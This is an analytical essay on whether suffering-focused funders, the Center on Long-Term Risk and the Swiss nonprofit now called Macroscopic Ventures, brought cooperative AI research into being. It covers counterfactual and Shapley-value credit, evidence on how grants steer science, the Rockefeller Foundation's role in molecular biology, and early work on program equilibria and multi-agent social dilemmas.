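# Did Suffering-Focused Funders Bring Cooperative AI Research into Being?

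## Cooperative AI research and the people who funded it

Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help agents (machines, people or organisations) find and keep to outcomes that benefit all of them. It draws mostly on machine learning and game theory. The first foundation dedicated to it, the Cooperative AI Foundation, started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from a Swiss nonprofit now known as Macroscopic Ventures. That nonprofit took advice on its grants from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group whose main aim is to prevent suffering on an extreme scale.

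The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) that it helped to build up the field. One question is whether cooperative AI would exist at all without these people and their money. Another is whether researchers would have started later, studied different questions, or paid less attention to catastrophic risk. The answers could easily differ, and much of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in them. It therefore matters who they are, what they wanted, and how closely the funder and its adviser were tied.

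### What the field studies

Suppose two farms draw on the same aquifer, and each lets an AI system control its pumps. Each system can hold back or pump at the full rate. The table gives each farm's earnings for a season, in tens of thousands of dollars, with farm A's figure first.

| | B holds back | B pumps fully |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pumps fully** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

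If B holds back, A earns 5 by pumping and 3 by holding back. If B pumps, A earns 1 by pumping and nothing by holding back. A earns more by pumping either way, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. So both pump, and each farm earns 1, when each would have earned 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Each system did what its owner wanted, which is the usual goal of AI alignment. As long as each owner cares only about her own farm, aligning the systems more closely would not earn either of them more money. Cooperative AI starts from this problem. One solution is a conditional commitment. If A's system can prove to B's that it will hold back exactly when B's does, then B gets 3 by holding back and 1 by pumping. Repetition can also make holding back worthwhile. Suppose that after each season there is a probability *p* of another one, and that each system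 holds back until the other pumps, then pumps forever after. Holding back is then worth 3/(1 − *p*) in expectation, while cheating is worth 5 now plus *p*/(1 − *p*) later, so holding back is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. Researchers study whether learning systems would find such an arrangement unaided by using multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in an environment where each one's results depend on what the others do.

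The farms are in a mixed-motive setting, meaning that their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bargaining is another case, and in some ways a worse one. Suppose farm B's crops need more water, so it wants a bigger share. Many agreements would now leave both farms better off than all-out pumping, but the farms prefer different ones. Each system might hold out for the split its owner sincerely thinks is fair, and the two could end up at 1 and 1 even though both wanted a deal.

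Staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation have found definitions of the field inconsistent. Some definitions cover only building machines with the capabilities that cooperation needs. Others include any AI research that helps to solve cooperation problems, even those between people with no AI system involved. The wider the definition, the more of the field existed before the foundation, so the choice of definition affects how much credit anyone can claim.

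### From suffering to bargaining

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Adherents disagree about how strong this priority is. On a mild version, sparing one person a day of agony counts for somewhat more than giving another person an equally intense day of joy. On the strictest version, no amount of joy makes up for the agony.

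If effects on the far future should also weigh heavily in what people do now, as longtermists believe, then the worst possible futures are a greater worry than the early end of humanity. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk has in mind scenarios in which a large fraction of all future sentient beings live in intense, inescapable misery. It thinks these would most likely involve transformative AI, roughly AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.

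*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 research agenda, connects these concerns to game theory. Its primary author was Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics. According to its preface, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) quotes at length, s-risks might arise from malevolence, accident or conflict. CLR believed s-risks from conflict were among the most important, tractable and neglected, and it singled out strategic threats against altruistic values as possibly one of the largest sources of expected suffering.

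Threats can lead to great suffering because they work by targeting what the other side hates. An effective threat against an altruist, or an AI system acting for altruists, is to make others suffer on a large scale. Often the threat isn't carried out, because the target gives in or the other side was bluffing. Disaster comes when one party has committed to punishing refusal and the other to never yielding, each expecting the other to fold. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work CLR's grant fund supported, described in 2019 how agents can have strong reasons to make such commitments as early as possible, before they know enough to choose them well. The ability to commit, which got the two farms out of their trap, also makes threats believable. The agenda cites the Cold War as its historical precedent and warns that advanced AI could raise the stakes well beyond that.

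If this is right, one way to prevent extreme suffering is to make negotiations between AI systems less likely to break down. This may help even where alignment has failed. By 2021, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk was looking at ways to coarsely shape AI agents' values so that they would at least bargain cooperatively, whatever their other goals.

The weakest step is probably the ranking of conflict against other routes to an s-risk, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) presented as a belief and has since hedged. In 2020 CLR began a second line of work, on malevolent people and on how AI systems might come to prefer creating suffering. At the end of 2021 it also conceded that its best candidate interventions were still either indirect, such as more research, or not robust enough to carry out.

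The conclusion also does not depend on the ethics, which is more relevant to the question of credit. Someone who gives suffering no special weight but fears a war between states or companies armed with powerful AI has reason to fund much the same research. The Center on Long-Term Risk made this argument to donors in 2022, when it pitched its work on AI conflict to people who cared about worlds with many powerful AI systems but not particularly about s-risks. Concern about suffering led these particular people to cooperation research, but others could have come to it for different reasons.

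### The Center on Long-Term Risk

CLR grew out of the Foundational Research Institute and the Effective Altruism Foundation, two organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument. The team worked in Basel and Berlin before moving to London in late 2019. In 2020 it brought its activities on s-risks together under its present name, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* (2020). A British charity later took over the operations.

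The group had previously put more effort into public moral advocacy. It shifted towards research partly on the advice of other longtermists, most of whom worried more about extinction than about suffering. The group says the two camps had collaborated little until 2018. In 2019 it ran three workshops, and the one near San Francisco brought in 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large American funder that did not share CLR's focus, gave the parent organisation $1 million over two years.

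Still, CLR was tiny. It budgeted $994,000 for 2020, enough for about seven full-time posts, and $1.83 million for 2021, enough for nearly fourteen. It has not grown much since. The *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales gives its 2024 income as £2.31 million. An organisation of this size could influence a research field through its ideas, the people it trained, or someone else's money.

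### One funder under three names

The other party was the Center for Emerging Risk Research, founded in Switzerland in 2019. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the *Polaris Ventures* entry in the user-maintained wiki of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. By 2025 it was called Macroscopic Ventures.

Its wealth fluctuated widely in the relevant period. Earlier versions of the same EA Forum entry put its equity at around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that it could not readily sell. By July 2022 it had fallen to about $200 million. The $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation, announced in early May 2021, was therefore a third of the funder's equity by the late 2020 figure, or about 4 per cent by the late May 2021 figure. These figures come from a volunteer wiki, and the funder's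 audited accounts would be the proper check.

The best-documented source of the money is the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Ruairi Donnelly, a co-founder of the nonprofit, was also FTX's chief of staff. According to *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy report, he asked to receive $562,000 of his salary in FTX's own digital token at the employee price of 5 cents. At his request, FTX sent the tokens, about 11.2 million of them, to the nonprofit. Public trading then opened at $1, and the nonprofit made millions of dollars by selling. The Wall Street Journal also reported, according to the trade news site CryptoPotato, that most of the nonprofit's wealth came from this transfer. In Mintz's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer answered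 that the tokens were unpaid wages and had never been FTX's funds, and that nobody had accused his client of misconduct.

The nonprofit invests money as well as giving it away. The AI company Anthropic named the nonprofit among the investors in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021), and again in the next round.

The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry, last edited in April 2026, says that the funder gave around $30 million in grants in 2025. But an undated job advertisement from the funder, *Operations Manager*, gives $30 million as the allocation for grants and impact investments together. A second advertisement, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, describes a team of 14 deploying up to $100 million "this year", again in grants and investments combined. So the funder has been expanding, or at least plans to, but the two figures don't show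 that its grants have tripled.

### Is it a suffering-focused funder?

Judging only by the funder's public statements, the answer would be no. When the Cooperative AI Foundation launched, the funder described itself as working on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations", in a statement that did not mention suffering. In a recent profile, Macroscopic Ventures describes a future guided by reason and compassion, again without mentioning suffering.

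But this silence is weak evidence, because CLR is just as quiet in formal settings, though it is open about its priorities elsewhere. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* gives its constitutional purpose as the advancement of education, mainly about emerging technologies. Its entry in the charity register describes research into their risks and benefits, and gives no sign that the group exists to prevent astronomical suffering. Part of this is deliberate. CLR had adopted guidelines for discussing pessimistic views of the future with care, and it explained in Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Annual Report 2021* that much of its research stayed unpublished because drawing attention to s-risks might do harm. A funder could well have written the 2021 statement whether or not it shared CLR's ethics.

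All four members of the funder's board had ties to CLR. The Center for Emerging Risk Research's *Transparency* (2021) page lists them as Donnelly (president), David Althaus (vice president), Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. Althaus sat on CLR's board until December 2021. Vollmer left CLR's staff in June 2020, which led to a search for a new director, and later became a trustee. Kestenholz worked there part-time in operations until 2020. Donnelly chaired the trustees from July 2021 to July 2023, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees’ report* (2023). His appointment cannot explain the $15 million announcement, which came two months earlier, but CLR had already thanked him in 2019 for comments on its plans.

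The funder also granted CLR about $1.24 million, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which warned that it might have serious difficulty keeping up its operations without that support. At the end of 2021, CLR also expected about 1.2 million Swiss francs from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. CLR was advising an organisation on which it partly depended, and whose president chaired CLR's board from that July. It may therefore be misleading to treat the adviser and the funder as two independent parties who agreed when dividing up the credit for cooperative AI.

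An overlap in people does not prove a shared ethical view, however. CLR has long told donors that they might support work on s-risks because few others do, or because they doubt that the future will be good enough for extinction to be the main concern. The funder's present programme does not settle the question either. It includes cooperative AI, malevolent actors and the welfare of AI systems, which were all on CLR's list of important topics in 2019 or soon after, and animal welfare, a common cause among people who put suffering first. But it also includes AI governance and policy, which attract donors of almost every moral outlook.

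"Suffering-focused funder" is fair shorthand for 2021 if it means a funder run by people from a suffering-focused research group, with that group's advice. That a focus on suffering explains why the board approved a particular grant is still an inference, which the board's minutes or CLR's written recommendations could confirm or refute. The label fits the larger and more varied funder of 2026 less closely.

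### Main dates

- **2019:** The Center for Emerging Risk Research, later Macroscopic Ventures, starts work in Switzerland.
- **Late 2019:** CLR moves to London and publishes its agenda on cooperation and conflict.
- **2020:** NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosts a workshop on cooperative AI.
- **May 2021:** A commentary in *Nature* announces the Cooperative AI Foundation.
- **September 2021:** The funder commits $3 million to a cooperative AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University.
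- **July 2022:** The funder changes its name to Polaris Ventures.
- **Late 2022:** CLR cuts its planned budget for 2023 by 30 per cent after a funding shortfall.
- **2025:** The funder, by now Macroscopic Ventures, gives about $30 million in grants.

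## What it means to say that a funder caused a research field

The counterfactual impact of a funder is what actually happened minus what would have happened without that funder. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction, where "value" stands for whatever one has chosen to measure:

*impact of the funder = value of the actual world − value of the world without the funder*

Nobody can observe the last term, so anyone who claims or disputes credit has to estimate it, and must first decide what to imagine removing. They could remove the $15 million and leave CLR's researchers writing agendas and running workshops. They could remove the researchers and leave the money, which the funder would then have spent on something else. Or they could remove both, which may be the most realistic choice for 2021, given how many people the two organisations shared. Cooperative AI might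 have fared quite differently in each case.

### Four things that "the field" can mean

People also use the word "field" for several things. Suppose a donor whose brother died in a stadium crush endows an institute for crowd science. For decades, engineers have measured how people walk through railway stations, and they still do so on university salaries, so most of their papers do not depend on her. But the institute would not exist without her. The name "crowd science" may catch on because the institute prints it on its conference programmes, or engineers may have used it already. Studies of how a crowd turns deadly, which station designers had little reason to write, may depend almost entirely on her.

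Cooperative AI divides in the same way. The first part is the papers themselves, whatever their authors call the subject. The second is a shared name and a community of people who see themselves as working on the same thing and go to the same workshops. The third is dedicated institutions, such as the Cooperative AI Foundation. The fourth is a strand of research on catastrophic risk, which deals with threats and failed bargaining between very powerful systems.

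An institution nearly always needs a funder, because somebody has to pay the staff. "The foundation would not exist without its funder" is therefore the safest claim of credit, but also the least informative, since it leaves open whether the foundation changed anything else. Papers depend least on funders, because a game theorist with a university post can write one without a grant and without having heard the term "cooperative AI".

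### Existence, speed, direction and safety orientation

The crowd institute could change research in four ways. It could pay for studies that nobody would otherwise have done. It could bring forward a simulation method that station engineers would have found a few years later. It could move engineers from work on ticket halls to work on stadiums. Or it could lead the engineers who still work on ticket halls to check what happens at their barriers when everybody runs.

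| Effect | What the funder changed | A short test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Work happened that otherwise never would have | Look for people who were doing the work, or were about to, without the funder's money or advice. |
| Speed | The same work happened sooner | Find the next person likely to have done it, and estimate when they would have finished. |
| Direction | Researchers took up different questions | Compare funded researchers' questions with their own earlier ones, and with those of similar researchers who got no money. |
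| Safety orientation | Researchers pursued the same questions with risk in mind | Compare funded and unfunded papers on one question, and see whether the authors measured possible harms. |

Causing a field to exist differs only in degree from speeding it up, since "never" is a very long delay. How long a delay must be to count as "never" depends on why one cares about the field. If transformative AI arrives in ten years, for example, research on how to stop AI systems from fighting is of little use in year twelve.

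Telling direction from safety orientation is harder. Suppose two teams study how AI agents can make binding commitments. One measures how often the agents reach a deal. The other also measures how often an agent uses the same ability to make a threat. Both teams work on the same question, but the second has a different safety orientation. If a third team stops studying commitments and studies only threats, it has changed direction. The researchers' choice of what to measure is better evidence for either than introductions and abstracts, which are poor evidence because an applicant can easily add a paragraph about catastrophic risk.

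### Replacement, and money that attracts money

Replacement is the case in which someone else would have funded or done the same work. People often forget that the would-be replacement then has money left to spend on other things. Sempere discusses a made-up case in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets. Instead, the department spends that $500,000 on something half as valuable. In dollars' worth of nets, the charity's impact is $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000 = $750,000. If the department had nothing else to spend its money on, the charity's impact would be $500,000.

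Early money can also attract later money. In a companion case, the charity's commitment brings in $400,000 that the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The charity's impact is then $1,000,000 + $400,000 − $200,000 = $1.2 million, more than it spent.

The first funder of a research field could easily both deter and attract other donors. One donor might fund something else because the area already has a funder, while another might consider the field respectable enough for a grant only once it has staff and a conference. It is hard to tell which effect was larger because donors rarely publish what they considered funding and why they decided as they did.

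The Cooperative AI Foundation applies a replacement test to its own grants by asking whether the work is likely to happen anyway. It also gives less priority to problems that several groups are already racing to solve. This is a sensible rule, but a funder judging whether its own money is needed has some reason to overestimate the need.

### Why the credits can add up to more than the whole

A party's but-for credit is the difference it made, assuming everyone else would have acted the same without it. If a safe opens only with two keys, it would have stayed shut if either keyholder had been absent, so each gets full credit for opening it.

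The same thing happens with foundations. The numbers in this example are invented. A group of authors, A, writes a research agenda, and a funder, F, has money. A foundation needs both. With A and F alone, the chance that it comes about is 0.5. If advisers, C, also help, the chance rises to 0.9. Without A the chance would fall from 0.9 to zero, so A's but-for credit is 0.9, and so is F's. Without C it would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, so C's credit is 0.4. The three credits sum to 2.2, although the chance of getting a foundation was only 0.9. This happens even if nobody exaggerates, because each party's credit is calculated on the assumption that the other two take part, so it makes no sense to add the credits up.

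Given that the foundation came about, and assuming good advice never did any harm, the chance that it owed its existence to C is 0.4 divided by 0.9, or about 44 per cent. If there was a 60 per cent chance that another funder would have stepped in and done just as well, F's but-for credit falls from 0.9 to 0.36, while A's stays the same.

But-for credits can also sum to less than the whole. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. If one of them had not, the other still would have, so each man's but-for credit is zero and neither is credited with the invention.

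The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, avoids both results. To calculate it, one imagines the parties joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For the invented foundation there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | F adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, F, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A, C, F | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| F, A, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
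| F, C, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, F | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, F, A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.383** | **0.383** | **0.133** |

The averages always sum to the total, here 0.9, because the three contributions in every row do. By the same method, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus.

But-for credit measures what the world would have lost without a given party. The Shapley value divides a joint result into shares that together do not exceed it. Whether cooperative AI would exist without its funders is a but-for question, so F's Shapley value of 0.383 is irrelevant to it. In the example, the foundation could not have existed without F. Shapley values become useful when several organisations each present the same success to donors, as has happened with the Cooperative AI Foundation.

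### Objections to giving by Shapley value

Sempere wanted donors to use Shapley values to choose grants as well as to share credit. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. Each donor gets a but-for credit of 15 if they fund P together, but only 10 if they fund Q and R separately. So two donors who maximize but-for credit may do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Donors who maximize their Shapley values would choose Q and R, because each gets 10 that way and only 7.5 from P.

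In the debate that followed on the EA Forum, critics changed the example so that Alice has already paid her $1,000 to P. Bob can now add 15 units by completing P, or 10 by funding Q. A simple Shapley calculation still favors Q, so if Bob follows it, Alice's money is wasted. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier made a similar argument against judging an act by one's share of a joint result.

In another example from the debate, a donor with $5,000 can save three lives through a project that another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to fund anyway, or one life through a project that nobody else will fund. The donor's money would make a difference to the first project only one time in a thousand, so giving to it saves an expected 0.003 lives. Splitting the credit equally between the two funders would instead value the gift at 1.5 lives, making the first project look better than the second.

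Defenders replied that these calculations misuse the method. Once Alice has paid, her payment is fixed and Bob is the only player left, so his Shapley value equals his but-for credit. They also argued that large funders' decisions are seldom fixed. Funders watch each other's grants and adjust, so a donor who always holds back when somebody else might pay teaches the others to hold back too. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values for donors in this position, who cooperate at least implicitly with others who share their goals. This is a good reply for donors still negotiating with each other. But defenders who make it also concede the critics' main point, because a donor has to work out what the others will do before knowing which of them are players.

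Shapley values are also difficult to use in practice. They require a value for every possible group of parties, including the empty one, which means eight groups for three parties and 1,024 for ten. Almost none of these groups ever existed. The result also depends on who counts as a separate party. In Sempere's invented example of a vaccination campaign in India, a charity's Shapley value fell from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when he split the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary.

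This matters for cooperative AI because the funder and its advisers were close. In the invented example, the Shapley values of F and C add up to about 0.517. If they count as one party, they get 0.45 and A gets the other 0.45. Their separate but-for credits add up to 1.3, but as one party they get 0.9. An organisation that appears under two names can therefore seem to have done more than it did, even if no one makes a false statement.

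### Multiple discovery

None of this arithmetic helps with estimating what would have happened. Sociologists and economists have some evidence on that, though mostly from other sciences.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton considered the thousands of cases in which scientists independently made the same discovery. A 1922 list already contained about 150. Such cases suggest that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people pay attention to the problem. Merton's boldest version of this claim was that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", a phrase the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes from a 1961 paper.

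If so, a funder can usually affect only the speed of research. But Merton himself wrote that if funders reduce the number of competent people working on a problem far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Nobody can say how many people are needed to make a solution likely within a given period, because historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton also noted that scientists often overlook a finding until somebody makes it again, so a funder who pays for a duplicate may still help the first version get noticed.

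Merton's argument applies fairly well to ordinary papers on learning agents, because the tools are cheap by the standards of laboratory science and researchers quickly post results that anyone can build on. It applies poorly to work on catastrophic risk, where too few people may have been working to meet his condition. It does not apply to institutions at all. Two people can independently discover the same theorem, but we have no comparable reason to expect two groups to independently create a Cooperative AI Foundation. Merton also counts attention among the causes of discovery, and a funder can pay researchers to attend to a problem.

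### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The economist Kyle Myers studied how much attention a grant draws to a topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children. Myers examined 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009 and the applicants' publications before and after.

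To isolate the effect of winning a grant, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call for proposals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

He then estimated how much money it would take to make scientists change topic, based on which calls they chose to enter. A scientist who applies for a small call far from their current work must value the money highly relative to the trouble of moving. Scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change the content of their work by 30 per cent, a common amount in the data. No common NIH grant is that large. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018),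 estimated that even a "qualitatively small" change would take an extra $1 million a year.

Similarity to a scientist's previous work affected the decision to pursue a targeted call far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile. The published abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) adds that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

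At $4 million per person, the Cooperative AI Foundation's $15 million would have shifted fewer than four people by 30 per cent. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because biomedical scientists have laboratories, staff and long specialised training, while a machine-learning researcher can often change topic with the same computers and much of the same code. A funder can also avoid most of the cost by supporting people before they specialise, and the foundation offers fellowships to doctoral students. The finding about closeness is more likely to apply to machine learning. If it does, the money would mainly have attracted people who already studied several agents learning together, and it would have been harder to draw them into questions about extortion between future AI systems.

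Counting funded papers may also overstate how much the grants changed what researchers studied. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied a Swedish research foundation's 21 targeted calls from 2011 to 2018. They compared the text of each call with the later publications of winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster, on average, than rejected applicants.

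Writing a proposal may itself give people new ideas and collaborators, and some rejected applicants presumably find the money elsewhere. People may also apply because they are already moving towards a topic, and matching on past work cannot fully rule this out. Myers's design is more convincing on the effect of winning, because budget limits rather than merit separated his groups. Still, the Swedish result should make both sides of the argument about cooperative AI more cautious. A funder's call might influence people who receive no money, and its grantees might have done their later work without the grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation could test this directly by following up the applicants it rejected.

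### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation made the best-known attempt by a foundation to build a whole field, a kind of case that neither Merton nor Myers deals with. From 1932 its natural sciences division, under the physicist Warren Weaver, paid for biologists to use new techniques from physics and chemistry, such as X-ray crystallography. In 1938 Weaver coined the term "molecular biology". *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology*, an account by the donors' group Philanthropy Roundtable, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". The Rockefeller Archive Center makes the more modest claim that the foundation "set the stage".

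Historians have found the question much harder. According to Kohler (1976) in *The Management of Science*, Weaver's idea was not new to biologists, because geneticists and embryologists were already looking to chemistry for explanations. Weaver added management. He chose projects according to a plan, found scientists to carry them out, and paid little attention to the boundaries between disciplines.

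Kohler's account also shows how much depended on one appointment. The previous director, a plant physiologist named Herman Spoehr, had wanted to develop the basic sciences behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in 1931. If he had stayed, the foundation would probably have spent the same money differently. The money and the person who decided how to use it therefore had separate effects, and this distinction matters equally for a funder and its advisers.

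The foundation knew that its money could steer research. A 1934 internal review, which Kohler quotes, warned that if a foundation announces an interest in a subject, "there will be plenty of institutions that will develop a zeal" for it. Some of that zeal will be real and some will end when the grant does, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference for the first few years.

In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the view that Rockefeller's money had been central. According to García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, she argued that the foundation sped up the spread of molecular methods through the life sciences but did not directly bring about the discipline, which emerged in the 1960s. The foundation had been one of the steadiest sources of funds between 1930 and 1960, but that did not mean the discipline depended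 on it. Four historians published replies, and Abir-Am answered them. The foundation's impact remains a central topic among historians, according to *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective*, and they disagree on whether the discipline began in the 1930s or after the Second World War.

This disagreement is at least partly about what a field is. Weaver supplied the name. In a later book, which García Deister quotes, Kohler described him as organising the social machinery of research, meaning its projects, schools and networks. If a field consists of that machinery, it makes sense to start the story in the 1930s and give Rockefeller much of the credit. The story starts later and has other causes if a field is a discipline with its own identity. Abir-Am in effect argues that the foundation affected how fast the discipline developed but had little or no effect on whether it came to exist.

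Cooperative AI had far more potential funders than biology did in the 1930s. According to Kohler, large private foundations were the most significant patrons of academic science in the United States before the Second World War, so a biologist whom Weaver turned down had few other sources of money. In 2021 a researcher who studied learning agents could turn to universities, government agencies or AI companies. If one funder had declined to support an ordinary paper, another was therefore much more likely to step in than in the 1930s. But these funders had less obvious reason to pay for research on threats between powerful AI systems, so a funder of that work may have been harder to replace, more like the Rockefeller Foundation in Weaver's time.

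## Research on cooperation between machines before the dedicated money

The Swiss nonprofit behind the Cooperative AI Foundation only started work in 2019, so it cannot have paid for research published earlier. By then game theorists knew how programs that read each other's code could cooperate, and researchers at AI companies were training agents in simulated social dilemmas. In 2020 a safety centre at Berkeley, which focused on human control of AI rather than suffering, added cooperation between AI systems to its plans.

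### Programs that read each other

The two farms on one aquifer could escape their dilemma through a conditional commitment, an idea that Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, made precise. He started from a familiar fact about computers: a program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file, which other programs can read. Suppose each farmer hands in a program, and each program can read the other's text before it selects an action. Both farmers hand in the same one:

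*If the other program's text is the same as this one, hold back. Otherwise, pump.*

The texts match, so both systems hold back and each farm earns 3. If farmer B hands in anything else, the texts no longer match and A's system pumps. B's farm then earns 1 if its system pumps too, and nothing if it holds back. Both are worse than 3, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The argument works for any prisoner's dilemma, even one played only once, because a farmer who switches gets at most the payoff from joint pumping, which is always lower than the payoff from joint restraint.

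He then proved a much more general result. In any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could get if all the others tried to minimize her payoff. For each farm, that minimum is 1. Suppose A's system pumps half the time while B's always holds back. A then earns 4 on average and B earns 1.5. Because both earn more than 1, a pair of programs can sustain this unequal outcome, or the reverse, in which B earns 4.

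Because many deals are stable, the farmers may choose different ones. If farmer A submits a program for the deal that favours A, and farmer B submits one for the deal that favours B, the texts differ, so each system punishes the other and both farms earn 1. Tennenholtz showed that good agreements can be stable, but not how the players would settle on one.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) note in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described an equivalent of the self-comparing program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz later brought it into research on multi-agent systems, and others generalised it. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* extends the result to a wider class of programs and reduces players' payoffs according to the computing time they use. Merton's account would lead us to expect such repeated discovery, because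 the problem needs little more than pen and paper, although Tennenholtz did know of Howard's work.

The program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to one copy of the code. The comment doesn't change what the program does, but the texts now differ, so the copies stop cooperating.

Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots look as if they should get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but they don't:

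1. Let *P* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove the conditional "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, covers formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. Whenever such a system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.
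4. So *P* has a proof. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, since only their behaviour matters. As long as the rules of proof are sound, no program can exploit a FairBot, because a FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate back. But searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computing. Andrew Critch later proved a version of the result for programs with limited resources.

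FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regarded as a fault. Their improved version, PrudentBot, defects against that program. In the farms' terms, PrudentBot would earn 5 and leave the other farm with nothing, whereas FairBot would have earned 3 for each farm. Barasz and colleagues were asking how a rational agent should act, which overlaps with cooperative AI's question of how everyone can do better but is not quite the same.

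They developed these results at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that works on keeping advanced AI under control and has no special focus on suffering. A version of the work also appeared outside the safety community, at a multi-agent workshop of a mainstream AI conference, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). Suffering-focused researchers had also contributed before the foundation existed. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018), which CLR republished on its website, offered another remedy for fragility.

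### Agents that learn in social dilemmas

Tennenholtz's farmers write their programs themselves, but many AI systems learn how to behave by trial and error. A four-cell table is also too simple to describe most of what these systems do. Pumping, for example, takes months and lowers the water for both farms. A Markov game can include such changes. In each state, such as a water level, the players' actions together determine what each player earns and how likely each next state is. The farms' table is a Markov game with only one state. Michael Littman proposed Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning in 1994.

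Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used Markov games to study dilemmas in which no button says "cooperate". An agent has to learn a whole pattern of behaviour that amounts to cooperating or defecting. To check whether a game is a dilemma, they sorted trained agents into cooperators and defectors, played them against each other, and entered the average results in a table. Let *R* be what each player gets when both cooperate and *P* what each gets when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator *S*. The game is a social dilemma if

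- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*;
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*; and
- *T* > *R* (greed), or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

The farms meet all three conditions (3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 5), and their owners have reasons for both greed (5 > 3) and fear (1 > 0).

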